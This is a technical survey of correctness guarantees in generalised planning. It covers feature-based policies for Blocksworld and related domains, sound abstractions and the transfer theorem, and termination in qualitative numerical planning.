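# Correctness guarantees in generalised planning: sound abstractions and learned policies

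## Planning domains, instances and general plans

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time. A program called a planner is given a starting situation, the available actions and a goal, and it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Generalised planning is harder because it seeks one plan, or one rule for choosing actions, that solves every problem in a family, however many objects each problem has. For example, a method for clearing the bottom block of a tower should work whether the tower has three blocks or three thousand. Such a family usually has infinitely many problems, so a method cannot be tested on all of them. Without a proof that the method is correct, one can only trust that it will work on problems beyond the tested examples.

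### Domains, instances and states

Most planning researchers write their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which separates what a family of problems shares from what is particular to each one. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines a *domain* as a set of predicates and a set of action schemas. A predicate such as on(x, y) has open slots for objects. An action schema also has open slots, and it lists preconditions (what must hold before the action) and effects (what becomes true or false after it). The paper defines an *instance* as one problem of the domain, with a finite set of objects, an initial state and a goal.

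The usual toy domain is Blocksworld, in which a gripper that can hold one block at a time rearranges blocks on a table. The version with four schemas looks like this:

| Schema | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty |
| Putdown(x) | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) |
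| Unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |
| Stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |

Filling the slots with objects turns a predicate into a *ground atom*, such as on(c, b), and a schema into a *ground action*, such as Unstack(c, b). A *state* is the set of ground atoms that are true. Under the closed-world assumption, every atom missing from the set is false. In an example from *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024), a dog is not dirty if dirty(dog) is not in the state. A ground action is applicable in a state s when its preconditions hold in s. Applying it removes the atoms it makes false, Eff⁻, and adds the atoms it makes true, Eff⁺, which gives the successor state s′ = (s \ Eff⁻) ∪ Eff⁺. The *goal* is a set of conditions that the final state must meet.

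One instance has four blocks, with c on b, b on a, a and d on the table, and the gripper empty. The goal is clear(a). One plan is Unstack(c, b), Putdown(c), Unstack(b, a). It ends with b still in the gripper, which is allowed because the goal concerns only block a.

### From one instance to a class

A *class of instances*, Q, is the set of instances that a general plan has to solve. In *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, Bonet and Geffner (2023) use three common Blocksworld classes: all instances, whatever their goal; instances whose goal is the single atom on(x, y); and instances whose goal is the single atom clear(x) and whose gripper starts empty. The small tower above belongs to the last class, Q_clear. A general plan solves Q when it solves every instance in Q.

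PDDL has no way to specify Q. Stein and colleagues point out that researchers usually leave it implicit, either in a fixed set of benchmark instances or in the code that generates them. This matters even in Blocksworld. In their tutorial *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan*, Geffner and Bonet (2026) give the example of a state description with A on B, B on C and C on A. It uses the predicates properly but corresponds to no real arrangement of blocks. No method can clear A there, because no block in the ring is clear to begin with. Any proof that a method solves Q_clear therefore relies on Q_clear excluding such states.

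No fixed sequence of actions can solve every instance of an infinite class. *On Plans With Loops and Noise* (Belle, 2018) gives the example of felling a tree of unknown thickness. Any fixed number of chops is wrong for some trees, but a loop that chops and checks until the tree is down works for all of them.

Attempts to reuse plans go back at least to 1972, when Fikes, Hart and Nilsson replaced the objects in old plans with parameters and stored the pieces. Modern work starts with Levesque (2005), *Planning with Loops*, which separated generating a looping plan from verifying it, where earlier work had relied heavily on theorem proving. The instances he considered differ only in a single number, and his planner guarantees that a plan is correct only for values of that number within bounds set by the user. In 2008 Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, in *Learning Generalized Plans Using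 Abstract Counting*, took a plan for one instance, turned its repeating part into a loop, and computed the instances on which the looping plan is guaranteed to work. In one of their examples, a van and a truck deliver monitors and servers in pairs. From a plan for six pairs, their algorithm derived a general plan that works whenever there are equal numbers of monitors and servers and at least three of each. Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein (2010), *A new representation and associated algorithms for generalized planning*, noted that proving a general plan correct means proving both that it terminates and that it reaches the goal, and that these questions are undecidable in general for plans with loops and branches. In 2011 Hu and De Giacomo, in *Generalized Planning*, defined the task independently of any one formalism, as a finite or infinite set of problems that may have unrelated state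 spaces but share the actions a plan may use and the observations it may test. They proved that for finite sets it is always decidable whether a general plan exists, though the worst case needs memory exponential in the size of a compact description.

In the running example, a robot must reach cell B in a row of cells. The plan "move right until you observe that you are at B" solves the problem for a row of any length, because the robot has the same two actions, left and right, in every row.

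### Why a policy cannot name an action

Blocksworld has no such common set of actions. An instance with n blocks has n ground actions each for Pickup and Putdown and n(n − 1) each for Stack and Unstack. The total is 2n², or 32 for four blocks and 20,000 for a hundred. Two instances whose blocks have different names share none of these actions. All instances share the schemas, but "Unstack" alone does not specify which block to lift, and with several towers on the table most choices are useless. This difficulty arises in all *relational* domains, which describe states by relations among objects, and most standard planning benchmarks are relational.

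Bonet and Geffner (2018), in *Features, Projections, and Representation Change for Generalized Planning*, got round it by describing actions through what they change. The instruction "pick up the clear block above x" makes sense in every Blocksworld instance, though it stands for Unstack(a, b) in one state and Unstack(b, c) in another. To make such instructions precise one needs *features*. A feature is a function defined on every state of every instance of the class, with either a truth value or a whole number (zero or more) as its value. Two are enough for Q_clear:

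- H is true when the gripper holds a block;
- n is the number of blocks above the target, the block that the goal wants clear.

Neither mentions a block by name. Bonet and Geffner (2025) show in *Learning General Policies From Examples* how a grammar can build n from the domain's own predicates. Each state also includes a copy of the goal, in which clear_g denotes the set of blocks that must be clear. By chaining the "on" relation, the grammar forms the set of blocks that are directly or indirectly on a member of clear_g, and n is the size of that set.

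A *policy rule* has the form C ↦ E. The condition C tests features in the current state, and for a number the only tests are n = 0 and n > 0. The effect E constrains how the features change over the next step: H or ¬H fixes the new truth value, n↓ requires a decrease of any size, n↑ an increase, and a question mark, as in n?, leaves the change open. A feature that E omits must keep its value. A transition from one state to the next is allowed if it fits at least one rule, and the *policy* is the set of all allowed transitions. Bonet and Geffner's policy for Q_clear has two rules:

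- lift: {¬H, n > 0} ↦ {H, n↓}
- put aside: {H} ↦ {¬H}

In words, the lift rule is "when the gripper is empty and there are blocks above the target, make a move after which the gripper is full and fewer blocks are above the target". On the small tower the target is a, the gripper is empty and n = 2. Two ground actions are applicable, Unstack(c, b) and Pickup(d). Both fill the gripper, but Pickup(d) leaves n at 2, so only Unstack(c, b) fits. Now the gripper holds c and n = 1, and the put-aside rule takes over. Since its effect omits n, the number of blocks above a must not change. Putdown(c) fits and so does Stack(c, d). Stack(c, b) would bring n back up to 2 and does not fit. Whichever of the two allowed moves the gripper makes, the lift rule next selects Unstack(b, a), n falls to 0 and a is clear. (The put-aside rule still applies at that point. It sends b somewhere other than on top of a,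 after which no rule applies and the run is over.)

Features need some restriction, because otherwise a trivial policy can solve every domain. Let h* be the length of the shortest plan from the current state to the goal. The one-rule policy {h* > 0} ↦ {h*↓} solves every solvable instance of every domain, as Bonet and Geffner remark in their 2018 paper, but computing h* is generally as hard as planning itself. They suggest admitting only features that a program can compute in low polynomial time. An ordinary planner is a general plan in the same trivial sense, since it is correct on every instance but still has to search for each solution. Some domains may have no good compact policy. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) names the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban as a domain where learning a nearly perfect one is hard or impossible.

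### Closed, safe and acyclic

A run of a policy is a sequence of states, starting from the initial one, in which every step is an allowed transition. The policy solves an instance if every run, continued for as long as the rules allow, is finite and ends in a goal state. This is a strong requirement because a policy can allow several moves from the same state, and the run must reach a goal state whichever move is chosen. For example, the put-aside rule alone left two moves open on a four-block instance.

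Three properties capture this exactly. Call a state a *dead end* if no sequence of actions leads from it to the goal.

- A policy is *closed* if, in every state it can reach that is neither a goal nor a dead end, it allows some next step.
- It is *safe* if it never reaches a dead end.
- It is *acyclic* if it has no infinite run. An instance has finitely many states, so this amounts to never revisiting one.

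Bonet and Geffner prove in their 2025 paper that a policy solves Q if and only if it is closed, safe and acyclic on every instance in Q. Suppose all three properties hold. Every run stops because the policy is acyclic, and the final state is not a dead end because the policy is safe. That state must be a goal, since a closed policy would otherwise have another step to take. Conversely, if one of the properties fails, then some run never ends, stops short of the goal, or reaches a state from which the goal is unreachable, and in each case the policy does not solve the instance.

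The tutorial by Geffner and Bonet uses a slightly stronger definition of "closed", which requires a next step in every non-goal state, including dead ends. Safety then follows from closedness and acyclicity, because a policy that entered a dead end would have to keep moving between dead ends for ever, which acyclicity rules out. Their 2023 paper therefore uses only two conditions.

The two-rule policy passes all three checks. If the gripper holds a block, Putdown applies and leaves n unchanged. If the gripper is empty and n > 0, the topmost block above the target is clear and rests on another block, so Unstack applies to it and lowers n. The policy is therefore closed. It is also safe, because Putdown reverses Pickup and Stack reverses Unstack, so Blocksworld has no dead ends among its real states. It terminates within 2n steps, because each Unstack lowers n, neither rule raises it, and a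 Putdown always comes between two Unstacks. The argument does not depend on the number of blocks, so it covers the infinite class.

Small changes break each property separately.

Without the put-aside rule, the policy is *not closed*. On the small tower, the gripper lifts c, and then no rule applies while b is still on a. This policy still solves every instance with exactly one block above the target.

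The policy is no longer acyclic if the put-aside rule is replaced by {H} ↦ {¬H, n?}, a variant that the 2025 paper discusses. The gripper may then keep putting c back on b and lifting it again, so some runs reach the goal but one never ends. In other settings, a policy can include a question mark and still always terminate. The tutorial has a policy for collecting rewards on a grid, where r is the number of rewards left and d is the distance to the nearest one: {r > 0, d > 0} ↦ {d↓} and {r > 0, d = 0} ↦ {r↓, d?}. The distance may increase after each pickup, but r never increases, so every run ends.

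A policy can be unsafe only in a domain with dead ends. Stein and colleagues use the Spanner domain as their example. A man walks a one-way path from a shed to a gate, collects spanners on the way and tightens loose nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once. Let d be the number of links left to the gate and u the number of loose nuts, and take the policy with rules {d > 0} ↦ {d↓} and {d = 0, u > 0} ↦ {u↓}. Picking up a spanner changes neither feature, so the policy never allows it. With two nuts to tighten and two spanners along the path, the instance becomes unsolvable as soon as the man walks past the first spanner.

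### Three different claims

The policy without the put-aside rule helps distinguish three statements that papers and their readers tend to confuse. Suppose someone fits a policy to a few Blocksworld instances that happen to have exactly one block above the target, and the resulting policy contains only the lift rule.

The *training claim* is that the policy solves every instance in Q′, the finite set used to find it. This claim is true here, and a computer can confirm it by enumerating all the states of those instances.

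The *statistical claim* is that the policy solves an instance drawn at random from a distribution D with probability at least 1 − ε. Whether it holds depends on D. If the program that generates the test instances puts two blocks above the target in one draw out of a thousand and one block in the rest, the lift rule alone solves 99.9 per cent of the instances. If the program always puts exactly one block there, the lift rule solves all of them.

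The *universal claim* is that the policy solves every instance in Q, and for Q_clear it is false.

The universal claim implies the other two if Q′ is a subset of Q and the distribution covers only instances in Q. Neither of the other two implies the universal claim without a further argument, and testing on larger instances does not by itself provide one. The 2010 paper by Srivastava and colleagues defines the asymptotic domain coverage of a general plan as the limit, as n grows, of the fraction of solvable instances with n objects that the plan solves. If the number of solvable instances grows with n, a plan that fails on exactly one of them at each size has an asymptotic coverage of 1, even though it fails on infinitely many instances.

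Recent papers often specify both the training and the test instances when they define the task. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) defines a generalised planning problem as a finite training set and a possibly infinite test set from the same domain. A solution is a plan that works on every instance in the test set, but an experiment can only sample that set. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they describe earlier work with language models, some of it their own. Programs written by the models solved 100 per cent of the test instances in 14 benchmark domains, but people still had to check by hand whether the programs solved all instances.

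There are two main ways to pursue the universal claim. The model-based route uses deduction. One describes the whole class by a single small model whose actions mention only features, shows that the model is faithful to every instance, and solves the model. The learning route starts from the training claim. One looks for the simplest rules that solve a few small instances and hopes that they generalise, which can sometimes be proved afterwards by analysing the rules. Geffner and Bonet argue that learning "isn't optional", because domains come without a specification of their intended states and deduction needs one. That is probably too strong in general, since people have written the specification by hand for a good number of standard domains. The specification is then an input to the proof and, like any other input, could be wrong.

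## Sound abstractions and why their solutions carry over

The model-based route rests on one theorem, which Bonet and Geffner (2018) proved for relational domains. Under a few conditions, a policy that solves a small abstract model of a class also solves every instance in the class, even when there are infinitely many. *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (Francès, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) compares this kind of guarantee to that of logic, where the conclusion is correct if the premises are, so errors can arise when the conditions don't hold.

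### Abstract actions

A policy rule only filters moves. In some states it may match no move, and you can't tell this from how the rule is written. An *abstract action* looks similar, but it is part of a model built on the assumption that the action can be performed whenever its preconditions hold.

Bonet and Geffner write an abstract action as a pair ⟨Pre; Eff⟩. The preconditions make the same tests as the condition of a policy rule. The effects use the same notation without the question mark, and n↑ and n↓ now stand for changes by an unknown positive whole amount that never takes the number below zero. An action with the effect n↓ must have n > 0 among its preconditions. The two moves for Q_clear, the class whose goal is to clear a target block x, become:

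- lift = ⟨¬H, n > 0; H, n↓⟩
- put aside = ⟨H; ¬H⟩

As before, H is true when the gripper holds a block, and n is the number of blocks above the target. Each feature has three possibilities in the preconditions and three in the effects, so k features give at most 3²ᵏ abstract actions. H and n therefore give at most 81, while the instances of Q_clear together have infinitely many ground actions.

An abstract action *represents* a ground action a in a state s if both are applicable in s and they change the features in the same way:

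- if a changes the truth value of a Boolean feature, Eff lists the new value;
- if Eff lists a Boolean value, it holds after a;
- a lowers a number exactly when Eff lists a decrease, and raises it exactly when Eff lists an increase.

A feature that Eff omits must therefore keep its value. This turns out to matter a great deal.

An abstract action is *sound* for Q if, whenever its preconditions hold in a reachable state of any instance in Q, it represents at least one ground action in that state. Lift and put aside are sound for Q_clear for the same reasons that the two-rule policy is closed. An empty gripper can always unstack the topmost block above the target, and a gripper holding a block can always put it on the table.

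Whether an action is sound depends on the domain and the choice of features. *Guarantees for Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Bonet, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of Blocksworld without a gripper, where a single action moves a block straight to the table or onto another block. There the feature n alone is enough, and ⟨n > 0; n↓⟩ is sound. In the version with a gripper that action is unsound, because no ground action lowers n while the gripper is full. The paper also analyses a domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms, where the action for picking up a ball has "some gripper is free" as a precondition. Without it, the action would be applicable when every gripper is full and would represent no ground action.

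A set of abstract actions is *complete* if, in every reachable state, each applicable ground action is represented by some member of the set. Lift and put aside do not form a complete set because neither represents picking up the target itself, picking up a block from another tower, or putting the held block back above the target. Bonet and Geffner also give a sound and complete set for Q_clear, which uses five features and eight actions. The added features record whether the gripper holds the target, whether there is a block below the target, and how many blocks are neither in the target's tower nor in the gripper.

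### The projection and the transfer theorem

The actions become a planning problem once we add an initial condition I_F and a goal condition G_F, both built from Boolean features and tests for zero. This problem is the *projection* of Q onto the features F. Its variables are the features, and it contains no blocks. For example, (¬H, n = 2) is a state of the projection of Q_clear. Lift leads from this state to (H, n = 1) or (H, n = 0), because the model does not specify how much n decreases.

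A policy π for the projection chooses an abstract action from the Boolean features and the zero tests alone. It solves the projection if every run from every state that satisfies I_F reaches a state that satisfies G_F. Then π solves every instance in Q, provided that

- every abstract action in the projection is sound for Q;
- the initial state of every instance satisfies I_F;
- every reachable state that satisfies G_F is a goal state of its instance.

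The proof matches each concrete run with an abstract one. If s₀, s₁, s₂, … is a run of π on any instance in Q, and φ(s) denotes the values of the features in state s, then φ(s₀), φ(s₁), φ(s₂), … is a run of π in the projection. The initial values φ(s₀) satisfy I_F. Suppose the sequence is a valid run up to φ(sᵢ), where π selects the abstract action ā. The preconditions of ā mention only features, so they also hold in sᵢ. By soundness, at least one ground action represented by ā is applicable there, so the concrete run cannot get stuck. Whichever such action the run takes, the features change as Eff describes, so φ(sᵢ₊₁) is one of the outcomes that the model allows for ā.

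By induction, then, an abstract run accompanies every concrete run, step for step. The abstract run is finite and ends in a state that satisfies G_F, because π solves the projection. The concrete state at that point is a goal state, because G_F is sound. (The concrete run may reach its goal earlier, in which case it stops there.)

Every concrete run matches a run of the projection, but the reverse does not hold. For example, the projection allows n to drop from 2 to 0 in one step, although no Unstack action does this, so π must handle that outcome. The planner must account for these extra runs, but they cannot make an incorrect policy appear correct.

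### What goes wrong without each condition

Bonet and colleagues give an example of an unsound abstract action on a directed graph where the only ground action adds an edge. One feature counts the edges and another records whether a path leads from vertex s to vertex t. The single abstract action has no preconditions, raises the count and leaves the path feature unchanged. Suppose s and t are the only vertices and the graph starts with no edges. One can add a loop at s, a loop at t and the edge from t to s without creating a path from s to t. The only edge left to add is the one from s to t, which would change the path feature. The abstract action is still applicable in the projection, so a policy can keep raising the count forever there, but on the real graph it stops after three edges.

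A policy can solve the projection and still fail on some instances if the initial condition leaves out some starts. In one of Bonet and Geffner's examples, an agent has to reach a target cell in a rectangular grid of any size. The features are the horizontal distance Δx and the vertical distance Δy to the target. The printed policy moves the agent horizontally while both distances are positive, and vertically once Δx = 0 and Δy > 0. This policy solves the projection if the initial condition is that both distances are positive. But if the agent starts in the target's row, then Δx > 0 and Δy = 0, so no rule applies and the agent never moves. Bonet and Geffner allow such starts, so the printed policy needs one more rule.

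A goal condition is unsound if it also holds in non-goal states. Francès and colleagues present nearly the same two-rule policy for clearing a block, except that it puts blocks aside only when n > 0, and they describe its goal as clear(x) together with an empty gripper. The policy achieves clear(x), but n = 0 is not a sound goal condition for the combined goal. After the last lift, n is 0 and the gripper still holds a block, and the policy stops there. The condition {¬H, n = 0} is sound for the combined goal, and any policy that solves the projection with this condition must also put the last block down.

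*A policy that does not solve the projection.* A policy with lift alone gets stuck in the abstract state (H, n > 0), just as it does on real towers. The more practical worry is an error in the planner. For one of their four problems, building a tower out of all the blocks, Bonet and Geffner report that the planner they had used for the other three returned a faulty plan, and they switched to a different one. (Solving a projection is also a problem in its own right, because a run whose changes have unknown size might never end.)

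### From three blocks to fifty

For Q_clear, Bonet and Geffner use the initial condition {¬H, n > 0} and the goal condition {n = 0}. This initial condition excludes instances whose target is already clear. The condition {¬H} would include these instances, which need no steps. The policy is to lift a block when ¬H and n > 0, and to put it aside when H and n > 0.

Take a tower of three blocks with the target a at the bottom, b on a, and c on b.

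| Concrete state | H | n | Abstract action | Represents | Other applicable ground actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c on b, b on a | false | 2 | lift | Unstack(c, b) | none |
| gripper holds c, b on a | true | 1 | put aside | Putdown(c) | Stack(c, b), which raises n |
| c on the table, b on a | false | 1 | lift | Unstack(b, a) | Pickup(c), which leaves n at 1 |
| gripper holds b, a is clear | true | 0 | none (goal) | | |

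The H and n columns, read downwards, are the abstract run that accompanies the concrete one.

With fifty blocks in the tower, n starts at 49 and the run takes 97 steps: 49 lifts and 48 put-asides. The policy still has only three cases: empty gripper with n > 0, full gripper with n > 0, and n = 0. The arguments that both actions are sound and that n eventually reaches zero do not depend on the tower's height, so they also hold for fifty blocks.

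The arrangement of the blocks doesn't matter either. Suppose ten of the fifty form the target's tower and the other forty lie separately on the table. After the first lift, the abstract action "put aside" represents 41 ground actions, since the gripper can put its block on the table or on any of the forty. The 41 resulting states are different but have the same feature values, so the same abstract run matches every choice. Bonet and Geffner's planner solved this projection in 58 milliseconds, and the solution covers the whole class.

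### When the gripper holds the target

Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to this example, Bonet and Geffner's main one, because n = 0 is not a sound goal condition under their own definition. When the gripper holds the target a, nothing is above a, so n = 0. But a is not clear, because picking up a block makes its "clear" atom false. This state therefore satisfies the goal condition without being a goal state. It can be reached from the three-block tower by the actions Unstack(c, b), Putdown(c), Unstack(b, a), Putdown(b) and Pickup(a).

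Francès and colleagues point out that, in this encoding, H and n alone cannot distinguish goal states from other states. H is true and n = 0 when the gripper holds b and a is clear, but also when the gripper holds a.

The policy is still correct because it never picks up the target. The gripper starts empty, and lift is the only action that fills it. Lift must lower n, but the gripper can pick up the target only when nothing is on it, and n is then already 0. So every block the gripper holds under this policy comes from above the target.

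This is enough for the conclusion to hold, because the proof uses the soundness of the goal condition only at states on the policy's own runs. We can therefore weaken the condition to cover just those states. We can weaken the soundness of actions in the same way, and at least one other example of Bonet and Geffner's needs this. For the goal on(x, y), they assume that x and y start in different towers, and they use an abstract action that removes a block from above x and leaves the number of blocks above y unchanged. But moves that the policy never makes can lead to a state in which x is in y's tower with another block on top of it. Removing that block lowers both counts, so the abstract action represents no concrete action there. Their policy keeps x and y in separate towers until it puts x on y, so it never reaches such a state.

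One can check the original conditions before looking for a policy, and the result holds for every policy over those actions. But the weaker conditions depend on the policy, so one has to find it first and then prove something about which states it reaches.

For clear(x), a simpler fix is to change the goal condition to {¬H, n = 0}. If the gripper is empty and nothing is above the target, the target is clear, so this condition is sound in every reachable state. It excludes some goal states, such as the one in which the gripper holds b and a is clear, but soundness requires only that every state satisfying G_F be a goal state, not that every goal state satisfy G_F. With this goal condition, the action put aside must also apply when n = 0. The resulting policy works even if the gripper starts out holding the target, because put aside then represents putting the target down.

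Francès and colleagues needed the stricter property because their learning method looks for features that separate goal states from non-goal states. From a single instance with five blocks, the method found a policy with a third feature, c, which is true when the target is clear. One of the policy's three rules covers the case where the gripper is holding the target: if the target is not clear, the gripper is full and n = 0, the gripper puts the target down.

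### Getting closer to the package

In the second hard case the action itself is at fault. A truck on a grid has to fetch one package and deliver it to a target cell. Francès and colleagues describe this class, Delivery-1, with four features: the distance n_p to the package (zero while the truck carries it), the distance n_t to the target cell, and two Boolean features, C for "the truck carries the package" and D for "the package is delivered". Four rules suggest themselves:

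- approach: {¬C, n_p > 0} ↦ {n_p↓}
- pick up: {¬C, n_p = 0} ↦ {C}
- carry: {C, n_t > 0} ↦ {n_t↓}
- drop: {C, n_t = 0} ↦ {¬C, D}

These rules look correct, but they fail. The approach rule omits n_t, so it allows only moves that keep the distance to the target cell the same, and a move towards the package may change that distance. If the truck can move only to the four neighbouring cells, every move changes it. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, each move switches colour, so the distance to any fixed cell switches between odd and even. The approach rule then matches no move, and a truck that does not start at the package never leaves its first cell.

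Adding the change in n_t to the effects does not help. If the target is at cell 0 of a single row and the truck is at cell 3, approaching a package at cell 5 raises n_t, while approaching one at cell 1 lowers it. The Boolean features and zero tests have the same values in both states, so no precondition can distinguish them. An abstract action for approaching the package represents no concrete action when the package is at cell 1 if its effects include n_t↑, and none when the package is at cell 5 if they include n_t↓. So with these four features, no sound abstract action brings the truck closer to the package from states like these.

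Francès and colleagues repair the rule by making its effect non-deterministic: {¬C, n_p > 0} ↦ {n_p↓, n_t?}, where n_t? means that n_t may increase, decrease or stay the same. They note that such rules are strictly more expressive than the deterministic policies of the 2018 formulation. The matching argument still works, but the model now has to allow all three outcomes, and the policy has to reach the goal whichever occurs. It does, because n_t doesn't matter until the truck has the package.

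Replacing both distances with a single distance d would also solve the problem. Here d is the truck's distance to the package before pickup and to the target cell afterwards. "Reduce d" is a sound abstract action in both phases, given that the truck can reach both places. Picking up the package raises d from zero to the distance to the target, and dropping it there leaves d at zero.

The original approach action is sound until n_t is added to the features. An additional feature lets a policy distinguish more states, but every abstract action must then account for one more value. Bonet and Geffner's theorem takes the features and abstract actions as given. *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans* (2018) tries to overcome this limitation by learning both from sampled transitions.

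### Missed solutions

A sound abstraction need not be complete for its solutions to be correct. Leaving out a ground action gives the planner fewer moves, and treating a decrease as one of unknown size gives it more outcomes to handle. Both make the projection harder to solve, but neither allows a policy that solves the projection to fail on a real instance, because the proof does not require the abstract actions to cover everything an agent could do.

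An incomplete abstraction can miss solutions. For example, if the goal is to build one tower out of all the blocks, the actions lift and put aside cannot solve the problem, since neither adds a block to the target's tower. A simple general policy does solve it, by repeatedly picking up a block from elsewhere and putting it on top of the target's tower. A planner found this policy once Bonet and Geffner gave it the five features and eight actions of the complete set. Restricting conditions to zero tests can also miss solutions. If the goal is to leave exactly one block above the target, unstacking until one block is left achieves it, but no condition built from H, n = 0 and n > 0 singles out the states with n = 1. Any such goal condition that admits them also admits states with n = 2, so it is not sound.

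If a planner finds no policy for a projection, the class may be unsolvable, but the features may instead be too coarse, or a useful action may be missing.

### A definition in terms of logical models

In Bonet and Geffner's framework, an abstract action always stands for a single ground action. Cui, Liu and Luo (2021) lift this restriction in *A Uniform Abstraction Framework for Generalized Planning*. They describe both the class and its abstraction by theories in the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about sequences of actions, where a "situation" is a history of actions from the start. Each model of the concrete theory, meaning a structure that makes the theory true, corresponds to an instance. A *refinement mapping* m translates each abstract feature into a concrete formula or count, and each abstract action into a program of concrete actions.

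Their running example is an agent that has to clear the blocks above block A while keeping its battery charged. Unstacking a block uses one or two units of charge, depending on the block's weight, and dropping it uses one. The agent recharges when the level falls below ten. The abstract action for clearing a block translates into a two-step program, "unstack the top block, then drop it". The gripper is empty before and after the program, so the abstract model needs no feature for the gripper. The abstract solution is a loop that recharges when the battery is low and otherwise clears a block. Replacing each abstract action with its program gives a general plan for the concrete problem.

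To say when such a replacement is safe, Cui and colleagues pair abstract situations with concrete ones. The two initial situations form a pair, and the features must agree in every pair. There are then two conditions on what can happen next:

- *Back-simulation*: if an abstract action can lead to some abstract situation, its program can lead to a concrete situation paired with it.
- *Simulation*: if the program can lead to some concrete situation, the abstract action can lead to an abstract situation paired with it.

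Back-simulation gives a weak guarantee. If an abstract program *can* reach the goal, so can its translation, though the translation may also fail. Adding simulation gives a strong guarantee, because the abstract model then covers everything the translation might do, including running forever. The definition of a sound abstraction therefore requires, for every instance, an abstract model that meets both conditions. Each also requires a concrete situation to satisfy the goal whenever the abstract situation paired with it does.

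Bonet and Geffner need no separate simulation condition because their definition of "represents" already includes it. An abstract action represents only ground actions whose effects match its own. A program written in advance is not restricted in this way, so one has to prove that all its runs have the intended effects.

The two frameworks also differ in their goal conditions and in what they mean by "complete". Cui and colleagues' goal condition applies only to paired situations. No abstract action leads to a situation in which the gripper holds the target, so such a situation need not belong to any pair, and the gap in the clear(x) example does not arise. Bonet and Geffner's completeness requires a representation of every applicable ground action, whereas Cui and colleagues' simulation concerns only the programs that translate abstract actions. Lift and put aside satisfy simulation although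 they are not a complete set in Bonet and Geffner's sense.

Their guarantee is weaker in one respect, because their "strong solution" only has to achieve the goal on runs that don't abort. A run aborts when a test in the program fails or an action turns out to be impossible. Bonet and Geffner count a run that gets stuck as a failure, and their soundness condition rules out such runs. The difference is small for an agent that can search through the program's choices before acting, but more serious for one that commits to each action as it goes.

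Cui and colleagues also prove that when an abstraction is both sound and complete in their sense, an abstract program is a strong solution exactly when its translation is. A proof that the abstract problem has no solution then shows that no translation of an abstract program solves the class, though general plans of other forms might still do so. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) automatically constructs abstractions with both properties for a restricted family of problems.

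These definitions all refer to every model of a theory, and there are usually infinitely many, so the definitions alone do not give a way to check a given abstraction. In *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022) derived a sufficient condition in first-order logic that a theorem prover can test.

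## Termination when quantities are only known to rise or fall

A policy that solves a projection also solves the whole class, but only if every abstract run ends at the goal. For Q_clear, the class whose goal is to clear a target block, the abstract model doesn't guarantee this. Lift lowers n, the number of blocks above the target, by an unknown amount, so n may still be positive afterwards. The model therefore allows a run in which n stays positive after every lift. A real tower has finitely many blocks and each lift removes one, so n reaches zero after enough lifts. A proof of correctness has to add this fact to the abstract model without bringing back exact numbers.

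### Exact and qualitative numbers

Leaving out the amount discards information, since each Unstack lowers n by exactly one, but planning with exact numbers is undecidable. Helmert showed in 2002 that no algorithm can tell, for every such problem, whether a plan exists. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, note that this holds even with a single initial state and actions whose effects are certain. Such problems can encode Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about matching strings that no algorithm solves in general.

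In 2011 Srivastava, Zilberstein, Immerman and Geffner proposed a coarser model, the *qualitative numerical problem* (QNP). Its numbers rise and fall by unknown amounts, and a policy can test them only for zero, so it cannot use them to count. With b Boolean variables and v numbers, a policy can distinguish only 2^(b+v) situations. Q_clear has four such situations, and in each the policy can lift, put aside or do nothing, which gives 3⁴ = 81 policies. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) argues that QNPs are decidable because there are finitely many candidate policies and one can check each of them in finite time. The check is not trivial, because the numbers can still take infinitely many values.

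Bonet and Geffner write a QNP as a tuple ⟨F, V, I, O, G⟩, with Boolean variables F, numerical variables V, an initial condition I, actions O and a goal condition G. The actions have the same form and effects as in a projection, so lift and put aside are already QNP actions. A state assigns a truth value to each Boolean variable and a non-negative real value to each numerical variable.

A real-valued number, unlike a count of blocks, could fall from 1 to 1/2, then to 1/4, and so on without ever reaching zero. The definition therefore fixes some ε > 0 for the whole run and requires every change to be at least ε, except that a decrease to zero may be smaller. A policy solves the QNP if, for every ε > 0, every run that continues for as long as the policy allows reaches a goal state. Features in planning instances are whole numbers, so their changes are always at least 1. If n starts at r, lift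 can occur at most r/ε times (rounded up) before n is zero.

Another of Bonet and Geffner's examples has a nested loop. X and Y are both positive at the start, and the goal is X = 0. The action a = ⟨X > 0, Y = 0; X↓, Y↑⟩ lowers X and raises Y, and b = ⟨Y > 0; Y↓⟩ lowers Y. The policy applies b until Y is zero, applies a once, and starts again. Every run ends, because no action raises X and each series of b's ends when Y reaches zero. The number of steps can't be known in advance, since a may raise Y by any finite amount. The policy for collecting rewards on a grid works similarly, with X as the number of rewards left and Y as the distance to the nearest one.

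### Two wrong readings of a decrement

The 2011 paper translated QNPs into *fully observable non-deterministic* (FOND) planning problems, for which planners already existed. All variables in a FOND problem are Boolean. An action may have several possible outcomes, and the agent sees which one occurred. The translation makes three changes:

- a Boolean that records whether X = 0 replaces each number X;
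- the effect "X > 0" replaces each increment of X;
- a choice of outcomes, "X > 0 or X = 0", replaces each decrement of X.

In the translated Q_clear, lift leads from (¬H, n > 0) to either (H, n > 0) or (H, n = 0). A single step between two such situations is possible in the QNP exactly when it is possible in the FOND problem. The translation is not exact for infinite runs, where FOND planning has two standard views of how outcomes are chosen.

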